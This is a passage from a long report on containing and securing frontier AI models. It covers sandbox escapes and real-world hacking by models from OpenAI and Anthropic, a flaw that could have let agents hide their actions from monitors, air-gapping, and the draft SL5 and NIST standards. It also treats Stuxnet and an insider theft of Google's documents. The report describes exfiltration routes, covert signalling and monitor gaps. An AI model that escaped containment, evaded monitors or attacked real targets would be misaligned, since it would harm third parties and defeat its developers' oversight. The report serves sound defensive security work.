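The test was stricter than real conditions in one respect, since a model in training would not normally receive OpenAI's code and configuration files. It was easier to pass in another, because the attackers were existing models and the next training run is meant to produce a stronger one, which may find flaws they missed. OpenAI has therefore reserved computing power for continuous red-teaming. It has also made these tests part of its safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough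 to go ahead. A safety case for containment needs new evidence whenever the model or the infrastructure changes.

OpenAI decides for itself whether the argument is good enough. It says its internal Safety Advisory Group may review such decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Outside reviewers have seen part of the system. Soni and Mehraj report in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that evaluate AI safety, each sent a researcher to OpenAI between July 21 and August 11. The researchers found several weaknesses, one of which could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but neither nonprofit has verified the repairs. They assessed the monitoring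 system as it stood on or before July 21, so their findings do not show how well the October version works.

### Anthropic and outside evaluators

According to InfoCom, Anthropic began restricting its newest models' access to the open internet around October 9, two weeks before OpenAI's announcement. In *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, Zvi Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's July models, which repeatedly found new ways out of their sandboxes, with Anthropic's, which did not need to because a miscommunication had left their test environment with open internet access. Anthropic's models hacked real companies in three cases. One of the three models stopped after it identified its target as real.

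Better sandboxes would have helped with OpenAI's July problem but would not have prevented Anthropic's, where nobody had closed the internet connection. If a developer bans live internet access in all internal tests, staff can treat any working connection as a fault, but they still have to check for one.

OpenAI had a similar failure at a contractor, the security company Irregular. In a post about outside testing, OpenAI reports that Irregular told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. The name of a fictional target happened to match a real web address, and a model attacked the real site.

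The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had connected its agents to the internet to give them the tools a real attacker would have. In a small number of runs, the agents took sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs evaluations. The institute was ready to resume most evaluation work at the start of October. Banning live internet access would limit what evaluators can test, since some attacks are difficult to imitate realistically offline.

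### Whether to disconnect the cluster completely

After the July incident, Rafe Pilling, a director of threat intelligence at the security company Sophos, argued in IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox* that such tests belong in an environment completely air-gapped from the internet. Later events strengthened his argument. Software barriers failed in July because agents found unknown flaws, and they failed in September, at Irregular and at Anthropic because someone had misconfigured a system. An air gap protects against both kinds of failure because neither a software flaw nor a wrong setting can open a path where no connection exists.

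Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, questions whether separating AI data centres from the internet would add enough security to justify the burden on a company that did so alone, according to InfoCom. He argues that it would in effect mean stationing research teams inside the data centres, in Iowa or elsewhere in the world. With a full air gap, the engineers who now restart failed jobs remotely would also have to be on site at any hour.

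An anonymous OpenAI security engineer, also cited by InfoCom, describes another drawback of disconnecting a cluster. Training requires many tools and resources, and thousands of researchers build, alter and test the environments. A disconnected cluster would need a way to bring in each new tool, and every delivery could introduce malicious software. The engineer was tired of being told simply to unplug the models. But *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that the engineer considers secure sandboxing a tractable problem, though harder than it sounds.

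Some of the 2026 failures look avoidable without an air gap. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told IT Brew that OpenAI had perhaps been "a little sloppy" with its evaluations. OpenAI already had monitors that could have raised the alarm in July, and a working automatic stop would have shortened the September incident. The red-team results are harder to attribute to carelessness, because OpenAI had by then reviewed its connections and kept only a few, and its agents still found vulnerabilities in almost all of them.

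Pilling and Adler disagree less than they seem to, because Pilling was discussing tests of hacking skill and Adler was discussing entire data centres. A developer could run the most dangerous tests on a small air-gapped cluster and keep a few connections for ordinary training. Testers would have to work on site and bring in everything the test needs, but most researchers could keep working remotely. The September incident weakens the case for this compromise, because it happened during training, on a task that asked the model only to identify the author of a blog post.

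A full air gap would leave some of 2026's problems unsolved. Agents on a disconnected cluster could still try to take over its administrator accounts or communicate through shared processors. The monitors would also have to run inside the cluster, where an agent that succeeded might reach them.

Adler's point about acting alone depends on what competitors do. OpenAI and Anthropic have both restricted live internet access, so neither bears that burden alone, but the first company to adopt a complete air gap would still be at a disadvantage. Regulation could spread the burden. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to require frontier developers to secure the systems they control. If a government required an air gap, all developers under its rules would have to station engineers at their data centres, though developers in other countries might not.

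## Air-gapped government computers and official guidance

OpenAI's and Anthropic's clusters still have some outside connections, but the US government runs one of OpenAI's models on a supercomputer with no internet connection. The supercomputer, Venado, is at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico and has 2,560 NVIDIA chips that each combine a CPU and a GPU. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) announced an agreement to install a reasoning model on Venado for scientists at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three main American nuclear weapons laboratories.

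### A frontier model on Venado

According to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, OpenAI brought the weights of its o3 model to Los Alamos in May 2025 in locked metal briefcases under armed guard. Hand delivery is practical because a terabyte fits on one portable drive.

Sources differ on when Venado joined the classified network. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025) described the move as under way in early May. Vox dates the move to August and reports that scientists first used the model for general research. On August 28, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that o3 was running on Venado, which it said had moved "earlier this year".

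Scientists at the three laboratories use the model from their desktop computers, much as other people use ChatGPT. The air gap therefore surrounds a whole classified network with many users, not just one room. Such networks usually join distant sites through encrypted links, which keep outsiders from reading the traffic but separate it logically rather than physically.

OpenAI promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice from its researchers who hold security clearances. The air gap keeps nuclear secrets from outsiders, including OpenAI, but does not protect its model from the laboratory's own administrators.

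Neither organisation explained in its announcement how newer models or software fixes would reach the machine. Someone must carry them in or send them through a controlled link, so Venado may run an old version long after OpenAI's online customers have a new one. Vox reports that the move also cut off several unclassified research projects, which was a major reason for the laboratory's plans to open two more supercomputers in 2026.

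### How data crosses an air gap

At classified sites, an official has to accredit a room, including its walls, locks, alarms and wiring, before anyone may handle secret data there. Staff need clearances and leave their phones outside. Someone with a clearance also has to be on site to replace a failed part, which is much of the burden that Adler described for commercial clusters.

To bring in a software package, an employee typically copies it to a drive or disc and takes it to a separate inspection computer. That computer scans the files for known malicious code and compares their hashes with the supplier's published values. Once somebody connects a writable drive to a classified machine, the site normally treats the drive as classified too. Before anyone takes results out, a person must check that the files contain nothing secret.

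Sites that import a lot of data may use a one-way link, also called a data diode. This is an optical fibre with only a transmitter at the outside end and only a receiver at the inside end. Ordinary internet software cannot use such a link directly, because it waits for the other computer to confirm each delivery. Special software on the outside therefore sends the data with enough repetition to survive losses, and software on the inside checks that every file is complete. At 10 gigabits per second, a one-terabyte model would arrive in about 13 minutes.

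The direction of a one-way link determines what it protects. An inward link cannot carry stolen weights out, but it can still deliver malicious files. An outward link, perhaps for logs, keeps an attacker from sending commands in, but it would carry stolen weights out at full speed unless the site also capped its bandwidth. OpenAI could in principle send metrics and logs out of its training clusters over an outward link, but it could not use one to authenticate with an outside service, because a login needs a reply.

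### Classified cloud regions

Cloud companies sell a larger version of this arrangement. In a disconnected classified region, a provider such as Amazon or Microsoft runs much of its usual cloud software on separate machines in secure buildings, with cleared staff and no connection to the public internet. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that Microsoft had installed GPT-4 in such a cloud for American intelligence agencies. The model could process the agencies' files but was not trained on them.

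Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026) lists Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX as partners in agreements announced on May 1. Amazon and Microsoft had worked in classified environments for years, and it was not clear how much the agreements changed for them.

OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon allows deployment only through the cloud. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't* (2026), OpenAI keeps control of the safety software around its models, runs and updates the classifiers that check how the government uses them, and supplies cleared engineers. This probably gives the company more daily control than it has over a copy of a model running on a laboratory's own machine. But each classifier update also brings new software into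 a classified network.

Replacing a model requires a much larger import. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the Pentagon was about to finish replacing Anthropic's model for classified work, after a dispute with the company over the model's military uses. The Pentagon has to import the new suppliers' weights and software into each network where Anthropic's ran.

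### Plans to train on classified data

Venado and the classified clouds mainly provide evidence about using finished models, not training them. The Pentagon has also discussed training models on classified data, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which relays a March 2026 *MIT Technology Review* report citing a US defence official. Companies would bring a copy of a model into an accredited data centre and train it there on material such as surveillance reports. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company employees would see it only in rare cases and with clearance. Officials wanted to start with unclassified data, including commercial satellite images.

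The Pentagon does not appear to have confirmed that this training has begun. Vincent mentions early deployments of "military-tuned" models, but a company could use unclassified documents to tune a model for military work.

The evidence from Los Alamos is also incomplete. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science* (2026) presents building frontier-class models from weapons-test data as something that sustained investment would make possible, although Vox calls the records of more than 1,000 American nuclear tests "training data" for AI. Venado has about a fortieth as many GPUs as a 100,000-GPU commercial cluster, so it could more plausibly adapt an existing model than pretrain a new frontier one.

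The three weapons laboratories have built a prototype for training one model without pooling their data. Homeland Security Newswire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* describes the method, called federated learning. Each laboratory trains a copy of the model on its own data and shares only the updated weights. The software averages the three sets of weights, returns the result to each site and starts the next round. Si Hammond of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the laboratories, says the agency will need to train and retrain models on classified data.

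Sharing weights instead of documents can still reveal parts of the documents, because a model can memorise some of its training data. Guo and Tomlinson warn that it is difficult to prove a model has not done so. A cautious agency would therefore classify the trained weights at the same level as the data, so the developer could not take the improved model back to its ordinary cluster.

### How Stuxnet reached an isolated plant

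Anything imported to an air-gapped computer gives an attacker a possible way in. The best-documented example is Stuxnet, a program that sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium-enrichment plant in Natanz. Security researchers discovered it in June 2010. Journalists have attributed it to the United States and Israel, but neither government has officially acknowledged it.

The plant's control computers were not connected to the internet, but Stuxnet could spread on USB drives and in the project files engineers use to program industrial controllers. The security company Symantec traced the infections it studied to five organisations in Iran, which other researchers later identified as industrial-control firms. A contractor could therefore have unknowingly carried Stuxnet into the plant, though accounts of the first delivery still differ.

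A 2010 version of Stuxnet started when someone viewed the contents of an infected drive, because of a Windows flaw that Microsoft had not yet fixed. Some of its components carried valid signatures, made with keys stolen from two Taiwanese hardware companies. Once it found the right controllers, it changed the speed of the centrifuges and hid its alterations from the engineers' software. It needed no instructions from outside. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American think tank, estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 centrifuges.

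The usual inspections might well have missed the malware, because scanners for known malicious code cannot detect a new program and signature checks accept anything signed with a stolen key. A one-way link would have delivered the infected files intact.

Sabotaging an air-gapped AI cluster is easier than stealing from it, because a saboteur doesn't have to get data out. An air gap therefore protects the secrecy of the weights better than the integrity of a training run.

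A training cluster also imports far more than a centrifuge plant does, including drivers, firmware, code libraries and enormous collections of text. Guo and Tomlinson cite a December 2022 attack in which someone slipped a malicious package called torchtriton into the supply chain of PyTorch, a widely used library for training models. The package gathered files from infected computers and sent them over the internet. An air gap would have stopped it from sending the files, but it would still have run, and a different version could have altered the training instead. Poisoned text is even harder to catch because it contains no program for a scanner to find.

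A site can reduce these risks by importing less, building its software from source code that people have reviewed, and testing each delivery on a separate system. But a test system that differs from the real cluster may not reveal malware like Stuxnet, which stayed inactive on computers without the equipment it targeted.

Attackers who get past the inspection may find weak software inside. *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) describes an authorised exercise in which the model found flaws in highly sensitive government systems within hours. Senator Mark Warner went further and said the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems". The official told the Associated Press that the model could not necessarily have exploited the flaws in that time. Even on the official's more modest account, an air gap does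 not justify postponing repairs.

### NIST's draft for AI data centres

The draft by Guo and Tomlinson, published in July 2026 as SP 800-239, offers official guidance for computing sites more generally. They start from NIST's earlier work on scientific supercomputers and ask what differs in an AI data centre. Their model has four zones:

- The computing zone holds the accelerators and the networks between them.
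- The data storage zone holds training data and models.
- The access zone connects users and outside data sources to the rest.
- The management zone holds the systems for configuration, monitoring and logging.

Much of the difference between an AI data centre and a scientific supercomputer is in the access zone. A supercomputer mainly serves researchers who log in, while an AI data centre may also answer requests from the public and draw on outside data. Guo and Tomlinson place a data transfer node in this zone to move large files in and out quickly, which makes the node an obvious place for inspection. They add that some high-security sites can limit how fast data enters and leaves, but suggest no figure.

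They mention physical air-gapping only once, in a passage on legal compliance, where they say operators sometimes need it to keep training sets "untainted and legally compliant". They do not discuss it as a way to stop weights from being stolen or models from escaping.

Training across several sites makes an air gap harder to maintain. Guo and Tomlinson warn that connecting data centres exposes internal networks to public infrastructure, where attackers can intercept traffic. They recommend "zero trust", meaning that every user, device and program must continuously prove its identity and permissions, even inside the network. They combine this with hardware roots of trust and human approval for critical actions. These measures would also be useful behind an air gap, because they make it harder for malicious software to spread once inside.

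The draft covers only the computing environment, although it describes some threats from suppliers and insiders. It leaves the site perimeter, building, power and cooling, supply chain and personnel to a related project, so it mostly excludes the guards, accredited rooms and cleared staff that make an air gap work.

NIST accepted comments on the initial public draft from July 27 to September 25, 2026. The draft was meant to prepare for later security guidelines, and private companies may use it voluntarily. NIST guidance applies to national security systems only if the officials responsible for them approve it, so even a final version would not automatically apply to a classified machine like Venado.

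### What existing standards omit

In February, five months before the draft, the Foundation for American Innovation reached a similar view of the need for new guidance. It applied widely used security standards, including NIST's general catalogue of controls (SP 800-53) and the international standard ISO/IEC 27001, to a data centre that one company owns and uses only to train frontier models, a simpler case than the shared buildings in NIST's draft. The foundation concluded that the standards still work for ordinary computing but do not fit important parts of a training cluster. The NIST draft addresses some of these gaps.

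| Gap identified by the foundation | Treatment in NIST's draft |
|---|---|
| Most traffic stays inside the cluster, where conventional inspection is difficult | Recommends monitoring internal communication but gives no method for inspecting accelerator networks |
| An intruder in the management systems can spread across the cluster | Describes attacks on machine controllers and recommends hardware roots of trust |
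| Buyers depend on a few hardware suppliers and have little leverage over them | Describes supply-chain attacks but leaves supply-chain security to other work |
| Checkpoints are portable copies of the model and need strong protection | Discusses checkpoints mainly as a way to recover from failures |
| Stopping a run to investigate an intrusion wastes expensive computing time | Recommends real-time monitoring and workflows that survive hardware faults |
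| Few standards outside classified work cover signals that equipment gives off | Leaves physical security to other work |

Electromagnetic leaks matter particularly for air-gapped sites because they do not require a network connection. Computers give off faint electromagnetic signals, and a capable spy nearby may be able to recover information from them. Shielding and distance reduce the risk, and classified buildings often have both. Such a leak would probably threaten passwords and cryptographic keys more than model weights.

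For now, the Foundation for American Innovation recommends starting with NIST's controls for high-impact federal systems and documenting where a training cluster needs something different. Developers should treat checkpoint storage and the management network as some of their most sensitive systems. They should also prepare specific responses to stolen weights, altered checkpoints and poisoned data, for which the industry has no common vocabulary. Without a standard made for training clusters, each developer has to improvise its own controls, and outsiders have no consistent basis for judging them. The draft SL5 standard is an attempt to write one for defending against the most capable attackers.

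## The draft Security Level 5 standard

The SL5 Task Force published version 0.1 of its standard in March 2026. The Task Force began as a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, and is now a separate organisation led by Thiergart. In May 2025 Thiergart described the group as about 40 people from across the industry who wanted US developers to be able to deploy SL5 within three years. The institute's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* later put the number of participants at about 50, including decision-makers at AI companies, data-centre operators, chip makers and national security officials.

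The standard assumes an attacker at the top of RAND's scale, with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It is meant to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029 and does not require any developer to reach that level now. Version 0.1 therefore covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting, and a developer that followed all of it would still lack much of what SL5 requires. The Task Force wrote it as an overlay, a set of additions to NIST's general catalogue of security controls, and plans to build the complete version on the Pentagon's requirements for cloud systems that hold secret information.

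The Task Force does not appear to have published a revision. Thiergart presented the standard at a NIST (2026) workshop in July 2026, but that does not make it an official NIST standard. Her colleague Luis Cosio presented AI705, a companion set of rules for secure work areas and electromagnetic leaks. MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a recruitment page from a research training programme, lists the next version of the standard among the team's future projects.

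### From the outer wall to the weights

The standard divides a developer's buildings into Black Zones and Red Zones. A Black Zone has no network path to protected information and can be an ordinary office, even in the same building as a Red Zone. Any computer with such a path must be inside a Red Zone, which the developer builds to the rules that American intelligence agencies use for their secure rooms.

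The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone form a continuous soundproof barrier, with no windows unless safety codes require them. People enter through two interlocking doors, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are forbidden. Shielding and separate power equipment keep electronic signals from escaping through the air or along the power lines. Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if protected material is in the open, or within 15 minutes if it is locked in approved containers. A running cluster would presumably fall under the five-minute rule.

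The SL5 Network runs inside the Red Zones and carries the developer's work on protected models, from early experiments to deployment. It has no connection to any outside network. Like the classified network that Venado joined, it can link distant sites through encrypted connections.

Traffic between sites must pass through at least two encryptors from different suppliers, one after the other. If an attacker finds a flaw in one supplier's product, the other still protects the data. The link is less reliable, however, because it stops working if any of the four encryptors (two at each end) fails. The Task Force has not yet decided how developers should provide spares.

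The innermost zones, the Weight Enclaves, contain the weights of "covered" models, meaning those that need SL5 protection, and every system with direct access to those weights. The standard calls the enclaves air-gapped. They have no connection to the outside world, but a narrow, controlled interface lets code and requests in from the rest of the SL5 Network and lets answers out.

The standard allows only signed code to run in an enclave and forbids interactive programming sessions, which researchers often use to test ideas. Hardware also limits how fast data can leave. An intruder with a stolen administrator password could raise a limit set in software, but a physical limit stays in place even if every other defence fails. The standard lets developers choose a limit that suits the size of their models. Data too large to send over this limited link must travel on encrypted disks under guard.

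Racks that process covered models also need their own shielding, which must weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, a ten-billion-fold reduction in power. This is partly to stop spies from picking up the hardware's emissions with antennas. The Task Force also thinks an advanced model might be able to send messages by deliberately varying those emissions.

### One training job, from data to checkpoint

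If a developer wants to pretrain a covered model on a new collection of documents, the documents first go to a staging area physically separate from the internal systems. Software there looks for poisoned examples and hidden instructions meant to manipulate a model. People review whatever it flags, and only data that passes can move to the SL5 Network.

The Task Force concedes that this screening is weak, because nobody has yet found a reliable way to detect such content when a sophisticated attacker has disguised it. Developers therefore have to record which version of the detector checked each item, so they can recheck the item when a better detector appears. Rechecking can show developers which models to distrust because they learned from a poisoned document, but it cannot repair those models.

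Researchers write the training program in the wider SL5 Network, where they can try unreviewed code on confined machines. The finished program must pass security tests and receive a cryptographic signature before it enters the enclave. Every later correction must go through the same process. If a bug stops a run on 10,000 GPUs that each cost $2 an hour, a four-hour wait for testing and signing wastes $80,000.

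When the job starts, the accelerators check their own firmware and attest to one another before they exchange any data. The documents reach them encrypted, so the host computers that pass them along cannot read them. Engineers outside the enclave follow the run through metrics sent over the limited link. At 100 kbit/s they would receive 45 megabytes an hour, which is enough to graph the model's progress but not to carry detailed logs from thousands of machines.

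The checkpoints stay in the enclave, where the developer can also test, fine-tune and serve the finished model. Two people must approve operations on the weights, and at least one of them must be a custodian from the standard's most strictly vetted personnel tier. To use the model at another site, staff must copy it to an encrypted disk and carry it there.

Reinforcement learning on programming tasks fits this design less well. Code that a model writes during training is unsigned, so it cannot run in the enclave. It has to go over the limited link to a confined machine in the wider SL5 Network, and the result has to come back. At 100 kbit/s and two bytes per token, the link can carry about 6,250 tokens a second before compression, whereas a large run may generate millions. The Task Force suggests sending out less, for example by removing the model's reasoning from its answers. A covered model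 could also write only the plan for an experiment and have a less capable model outside the enclave carry it out. That may work for research, but it does not help when the training is meant to improve the covered model's own programming.

### Accelerators that do not trust their hosts

In an ordinary server, the host CPU can read the accelerators' memory, so an intruder who takes over the host can copy the weights. The standard requires accelerators that stay secure even if an attacker fully controls the host.

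| Requirement for the accelerator | Attack it is meant to stop |
|---|---|
| Its own root of trust, with an identity key fixed during manufacture | Replacing the chip with a fake or loading altered firmware |
| Memory that the host cannot read, whatever its privileges | Copying weights from a hijacked host |
| Encrypted links to other accelerators | Tapping the connections within or between machines |
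| Tamper protection for the computing cores as well as the keys | Opening or probing a chip while it works on unencrypted data |
| Checks on every program before it runs | Loading a program that copies out the weights |

Signing individual programs is not enough to meet the last requirement, because an attacker can combine authorised operations into an unauthorised one. Suppose an accelerator will multiply any input by a table of weights and send results to the host, both ordinary parts of running a model. A hijacked host could send an input with a 1 in the first position and zeros everywhere else, then request the product, which is an exact copy of the table's first row. By moving the 1 one position at a time, it could copy a table of 10,000 rows in 10,000 requests without running an unsigned program.

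One defence in the standard is firmware that accepts operations only in an approved order, so the host cannot request a result from the middle of a calculation. Another is to fuse many small operations into one large program that reviewers have checked as a whole. Both suit a model that repeats the same calculation for every user. They are harder to apply to interpretability research, because researchers need the intermediate results to study a model's internal calculations. If these checks fail, the enclave's bandwidth limit still slows any theft.

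The standard draws on Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design by Dhar and colleagues for Huawei's Ascend accelerators. The host gives the accelerator a region of memory, and the accelerator blocks the host's access before decrypting anything there and encrypts the results before restoring access. The design also checks the programs that make up each task. Dhar and colleagues tested it with the Llama 2 and Llama 3 language models and reported little loss of speed, but those tests do not show how it would perform in a training run on thousands of chips.

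Chips on sale today do not offer all of these features. NVIDIA's confidential computing, for instance, also relies on a TEE in the host's CPU, whereas the standard calls for accelerators that do not depend on the host for trust. The Task Force does not know whether suitable accelerators will be available in time, or whether the checks on combined operations are practical for training. Buyers cannot add most of these features later, so chip makers have to include them before tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory. Developers therefore need to state their requirements while the chip is still being designed.

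A developer also has to make sure that nobody altered the chips in transit. The standard calls for testing a sample of each delivery to confirm that memory protection works, attestation produces valid reports and the chips reject unsigned firmware. Inspectors should also examine critical hardware with methods such as X-rays. Sampling detects widespread faults much better than targeted sabotage. If an attacker alters ten accelerators in an order of 100,000 and the developer tests 1,000, the sample has only about a 10% chance of including an altered chip. Even if it does, that chip might pass, since a well-made backdoor would leave the tested features working.

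Buying from several suppliers would limit the damage if one were compromised. The standard requires this for the encryptors between sites but only recommends it elsewhere, where the market allows. Few companies make accelerators for frontier training, so most developers would have to rely on other precautions.

### Why training across several sites is difficult

The draft standard requires each Weight Enclave to be in a single facility and prohibits direct network connections between enclaves. Developers who train a model across distant data centres would have to change how they work. Neighbouring buildings might count as one facility, since the standard allows enclave traffic between buildings if it is encrypted and runs through hardened, alarmed conduits.

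A simplified example shows how large the problem is. Suppose two sites train one model with a trillion weights. After each step, every site has a gradient for each weight, a number that indicates how the weight should change, and the sites must combine their gradients before the next step. At two bytes per gradient, each site has to send two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. If a step takes ten seconds, the link must carry

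16 trillion bits ÷ 10 seconds = 1.6 Tbit/s

in each direction. Real systems can compress the gradients or spread the exchange over time, which would reduce this figure, while more sites or extra data could increase it.

The gradients take up as much space as the weights at the same precision. A link fast enough to exchange them could therefore carry the entire model out every ten seconds. A limit of 100 kbit/s would protect the weights, but a single gradient exchange would take about five years.

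The standard's alternative is to exchange encrypted disks. If couriers make one trip a day in each direction, each site trains on its own for 8,640 steps before the developer averages the two sets of weights. Two terabytes a day is equivalent to a connection of about 185 Mbit/s, which is enough for the data, but the long gap between exchanges is a problem. Researchers have trained models with exchanges hundreds of steps apart, as in the federated learning that the weapons laboratories are testing, but after thousands of steps the two copies may have diverged so much that their average performs badly. The disks can also be stolen, although a stolen disk is useless without its key.

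A developer could avoid the exchange by putting all the accelerators for one run in a single facility, if the site has enough land and electricity. The Task Force lists distributed training as a key open question.

### RAND's design for sealed inference centres

A data centre that only serves finished models avoids most of these difficulties. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities of this kind. The design splits the system into strictly separated parts and connects them through one-way links. The parts communicate through formally verified protocols, which are mathematically proved to follow their specification. RAND maintains that developers could build such a centre today with proven technologies, although in 2024 it judged SL5 unattainable. It recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so its claim is based on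 components that work separately and not yet on a complete centre.

Serving a model is easier to isolate than training one because less has to change. The weights enter once and never need to leave, the software can stay the same for months, and the only regular traffic is short requests and answers. During training, researchers keep altering the code, new data arrives, and accelerators exchange enormous amounts of information. Formal verification also suits serving much better, because a proof applies to one version of a program and engineers have to revise it when the program changes. Nevo notes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the code of leading AI companies can run to billions of lines, far more than anyone could formally verify.

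One-way links also suit serving a model. Requests could enter over one link and answers could leave over another, so an intruder would have no two-way connection to use. The operator would still need to limit the bandwidth of the outward link, or check the answers with a method like the one Rinberg and colleagues propose.

Limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access make the service much less useful. RAND acknowledges that they rule out many applications, and it recommends the centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Comer and Young (2026) separately made similar choices in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*. They listed the steps an AI data centre has to perform, removed every unnecessary step and feature, and set rules for the rest. Their centre has fixed software, no networking, few staff on site and strict limits on what anyone may bring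 in. Its users have to tolerate delays and interruptions.

Comer, who works at RAND, and Young also conclude that adding controls to a general-purpose system has "limited upside". This conclusion challenges the SL5 standard, which adds controls to a cluster that researchers must still be able to use for almost any experiment. But a training cluster cannot be limited to a fixed set of programs, because its users do not know in advance which ones they will need.

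### What the Task Force has not settled

Several of the standard's most important details are still open. The Task Force has not decided how low the bandwidth limit should be, how strong the shielding around each rack needs to be, or whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. A separate building would be much more expensive than a separate rack, so nobody can yet estimate the cost of compliance with much confidence.

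Under version 0.1, a developer's own security officer certifies its Red Zones, whereas government officials accredit classified rooms. The Task Force doubts whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance. A developer under pressure to open a new cluster would have a reason to be lenient. The government also has vetting powers, approved chip factories and stronger encryptors that a private company cannot normally use, and the Task Force thinks government involvement may eventually be necessary.

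Version 0.1 contains no measures specific to misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. Some of its controls would still prevent such a model in an enclave from contacting the internet, running unsigned code or quickly sending a copy of itself elsewhere. But if covered models send out experiment plans for weaker models to carry out, as suggested, a misaligned model could use those plans to influence systems outside its enclave, and the bandwidth limit would not stop a plan of a few sentences.

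### Cost, speed and lead time

Nevo, a co-author of RAND's 2024 report, estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. He also expects a company that invests heavily in security on its own to fall behind competitors that do not. Adler raises a similar objection to air-gapping training clusters. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that protecting training methods from highly capable states could require isolated facilities, intensive vetting and divided supply chains, with "major organizational trade-offs". Researchers who must wait for signatures and work in windowless rooms will probably produce less, and some may take jobs elsewhere.

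The Task Force replies that developers do not have to accept most of these burdens yet. Its stated mission is to let them activate SL5 within three to six months of deciding to, which is possible only if suitable chips and buildings already exist. A developer that waits for proof that a foreign state is trying to steal its weights will not be able to buy an accelerator with the right protections or easily shield a finished building. The Institute for Security and Technology expects that, without a special effort, SL5 will arrive only after AI systems can automate much of AI research, when the weights may be worth far more to a thief.

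Nevo argues that creating this option does not in itself slow AI development. That is plausible for research, standards and prototypes, but less so for buildings and chips, because a developer pays for shielded walls whether or not it ever activates SL5, and security circuits take up space on every chip that includes them. Whether early spending is justified therefore depends on how likely developers are to need SL5 before they could build it from scratch.

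Nevo proposes a smaller, less expensive first step, in which government-backed pilot facilities would serve models but not pretrain them. In an emergency, these facilities could also take in a model whose developer discovers after training that it needs stronger protection. Moving the model would not help if someone had already copied its weights from the less secure training cluster. IFP, the think tank that published Nevo's proposal, also recommends that US defence and intelligence bodies agree on guidelines for protecting weights and test the guidelines in a government facility.

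Estimates of the lost productivity are still mostly opinion. According to MATS, the Task Force is building a prototype SL5 data centre with frontier AI companies and plans to measure how well researchers work behind an air gap. Anthropic's prototype environments are also meant to test this. If the loss is small, developers could adopt the network rules well before 2028, although they would still have to wait for the accelerators.

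## An insider at Google: the Linwei Ding case

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, stole design documents for the supercomputers on which the company trains its models. The charges against him don't mention model weights. Google had given him access to confidential documents for his work, so he did not have to break in. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) describes the theft in detail. These are the prosecutors' accusations, but a jury later convicted Ding of stealing all seven categories of trade secrets listed in the indictment.

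### What he took

Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software that helps GPUs run machine-learning jobs efficiently. It authorised him to see confidential information about the hardware in its data centres, the software that manages it and the models that run there.

To guard against theft by employees, Google logged file transfers and used data loss prevention software, which monitors what leaves a network. It also compared door badge records with network addresses and alerted its security team if an employee's account connected from one place while their badge opened a door in another.

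Ding began uploading files on May 21, 2022. He copied text from Google's documents into the Apple Notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to his personal Google Cloud account. According to the indictment, this method helped him evade immediate detection. That was probably because the new PDFs no longer matched the originals. By May 2, 2023, he had uploaded more than 1,000 files, or about three a day.

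Three of the seven categories cover Google's TPUs, its in-house accelerators: the parts of the chip, the machines built around it and the software that runs them. Two cover Google's GPU machines and their software, and the last two cover a custom network card and its software. Together the documents described how to make thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

Published counts of the stolen material differ because they measure different things. In March 2024, the US Department of Justice alleged that Ding had stolen more than 500 files, and it raised the figure to more than 1,000 in the 2025 indictment. Prosecutors identified 105 of the documents as trade secrets at the trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

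### How Google found out

Less than a month after the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a Chinese start-up, emailed Ding about a job as its chief technology officer. Ding spent five months in China from late October 2022 and met investors on Rongshu's behalf. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company there, Zhisuan, to develop software for managing AI clusters. He did not tell Google about either company.

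On December 2, 2023, while he was in China again, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account. This was the first of his uploads that Google detected, and the company found it within six days. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work and had no plans to leave the company. On December 8, when Google had not yet found the earlier files, he signed a statement that he had deleted every copy.

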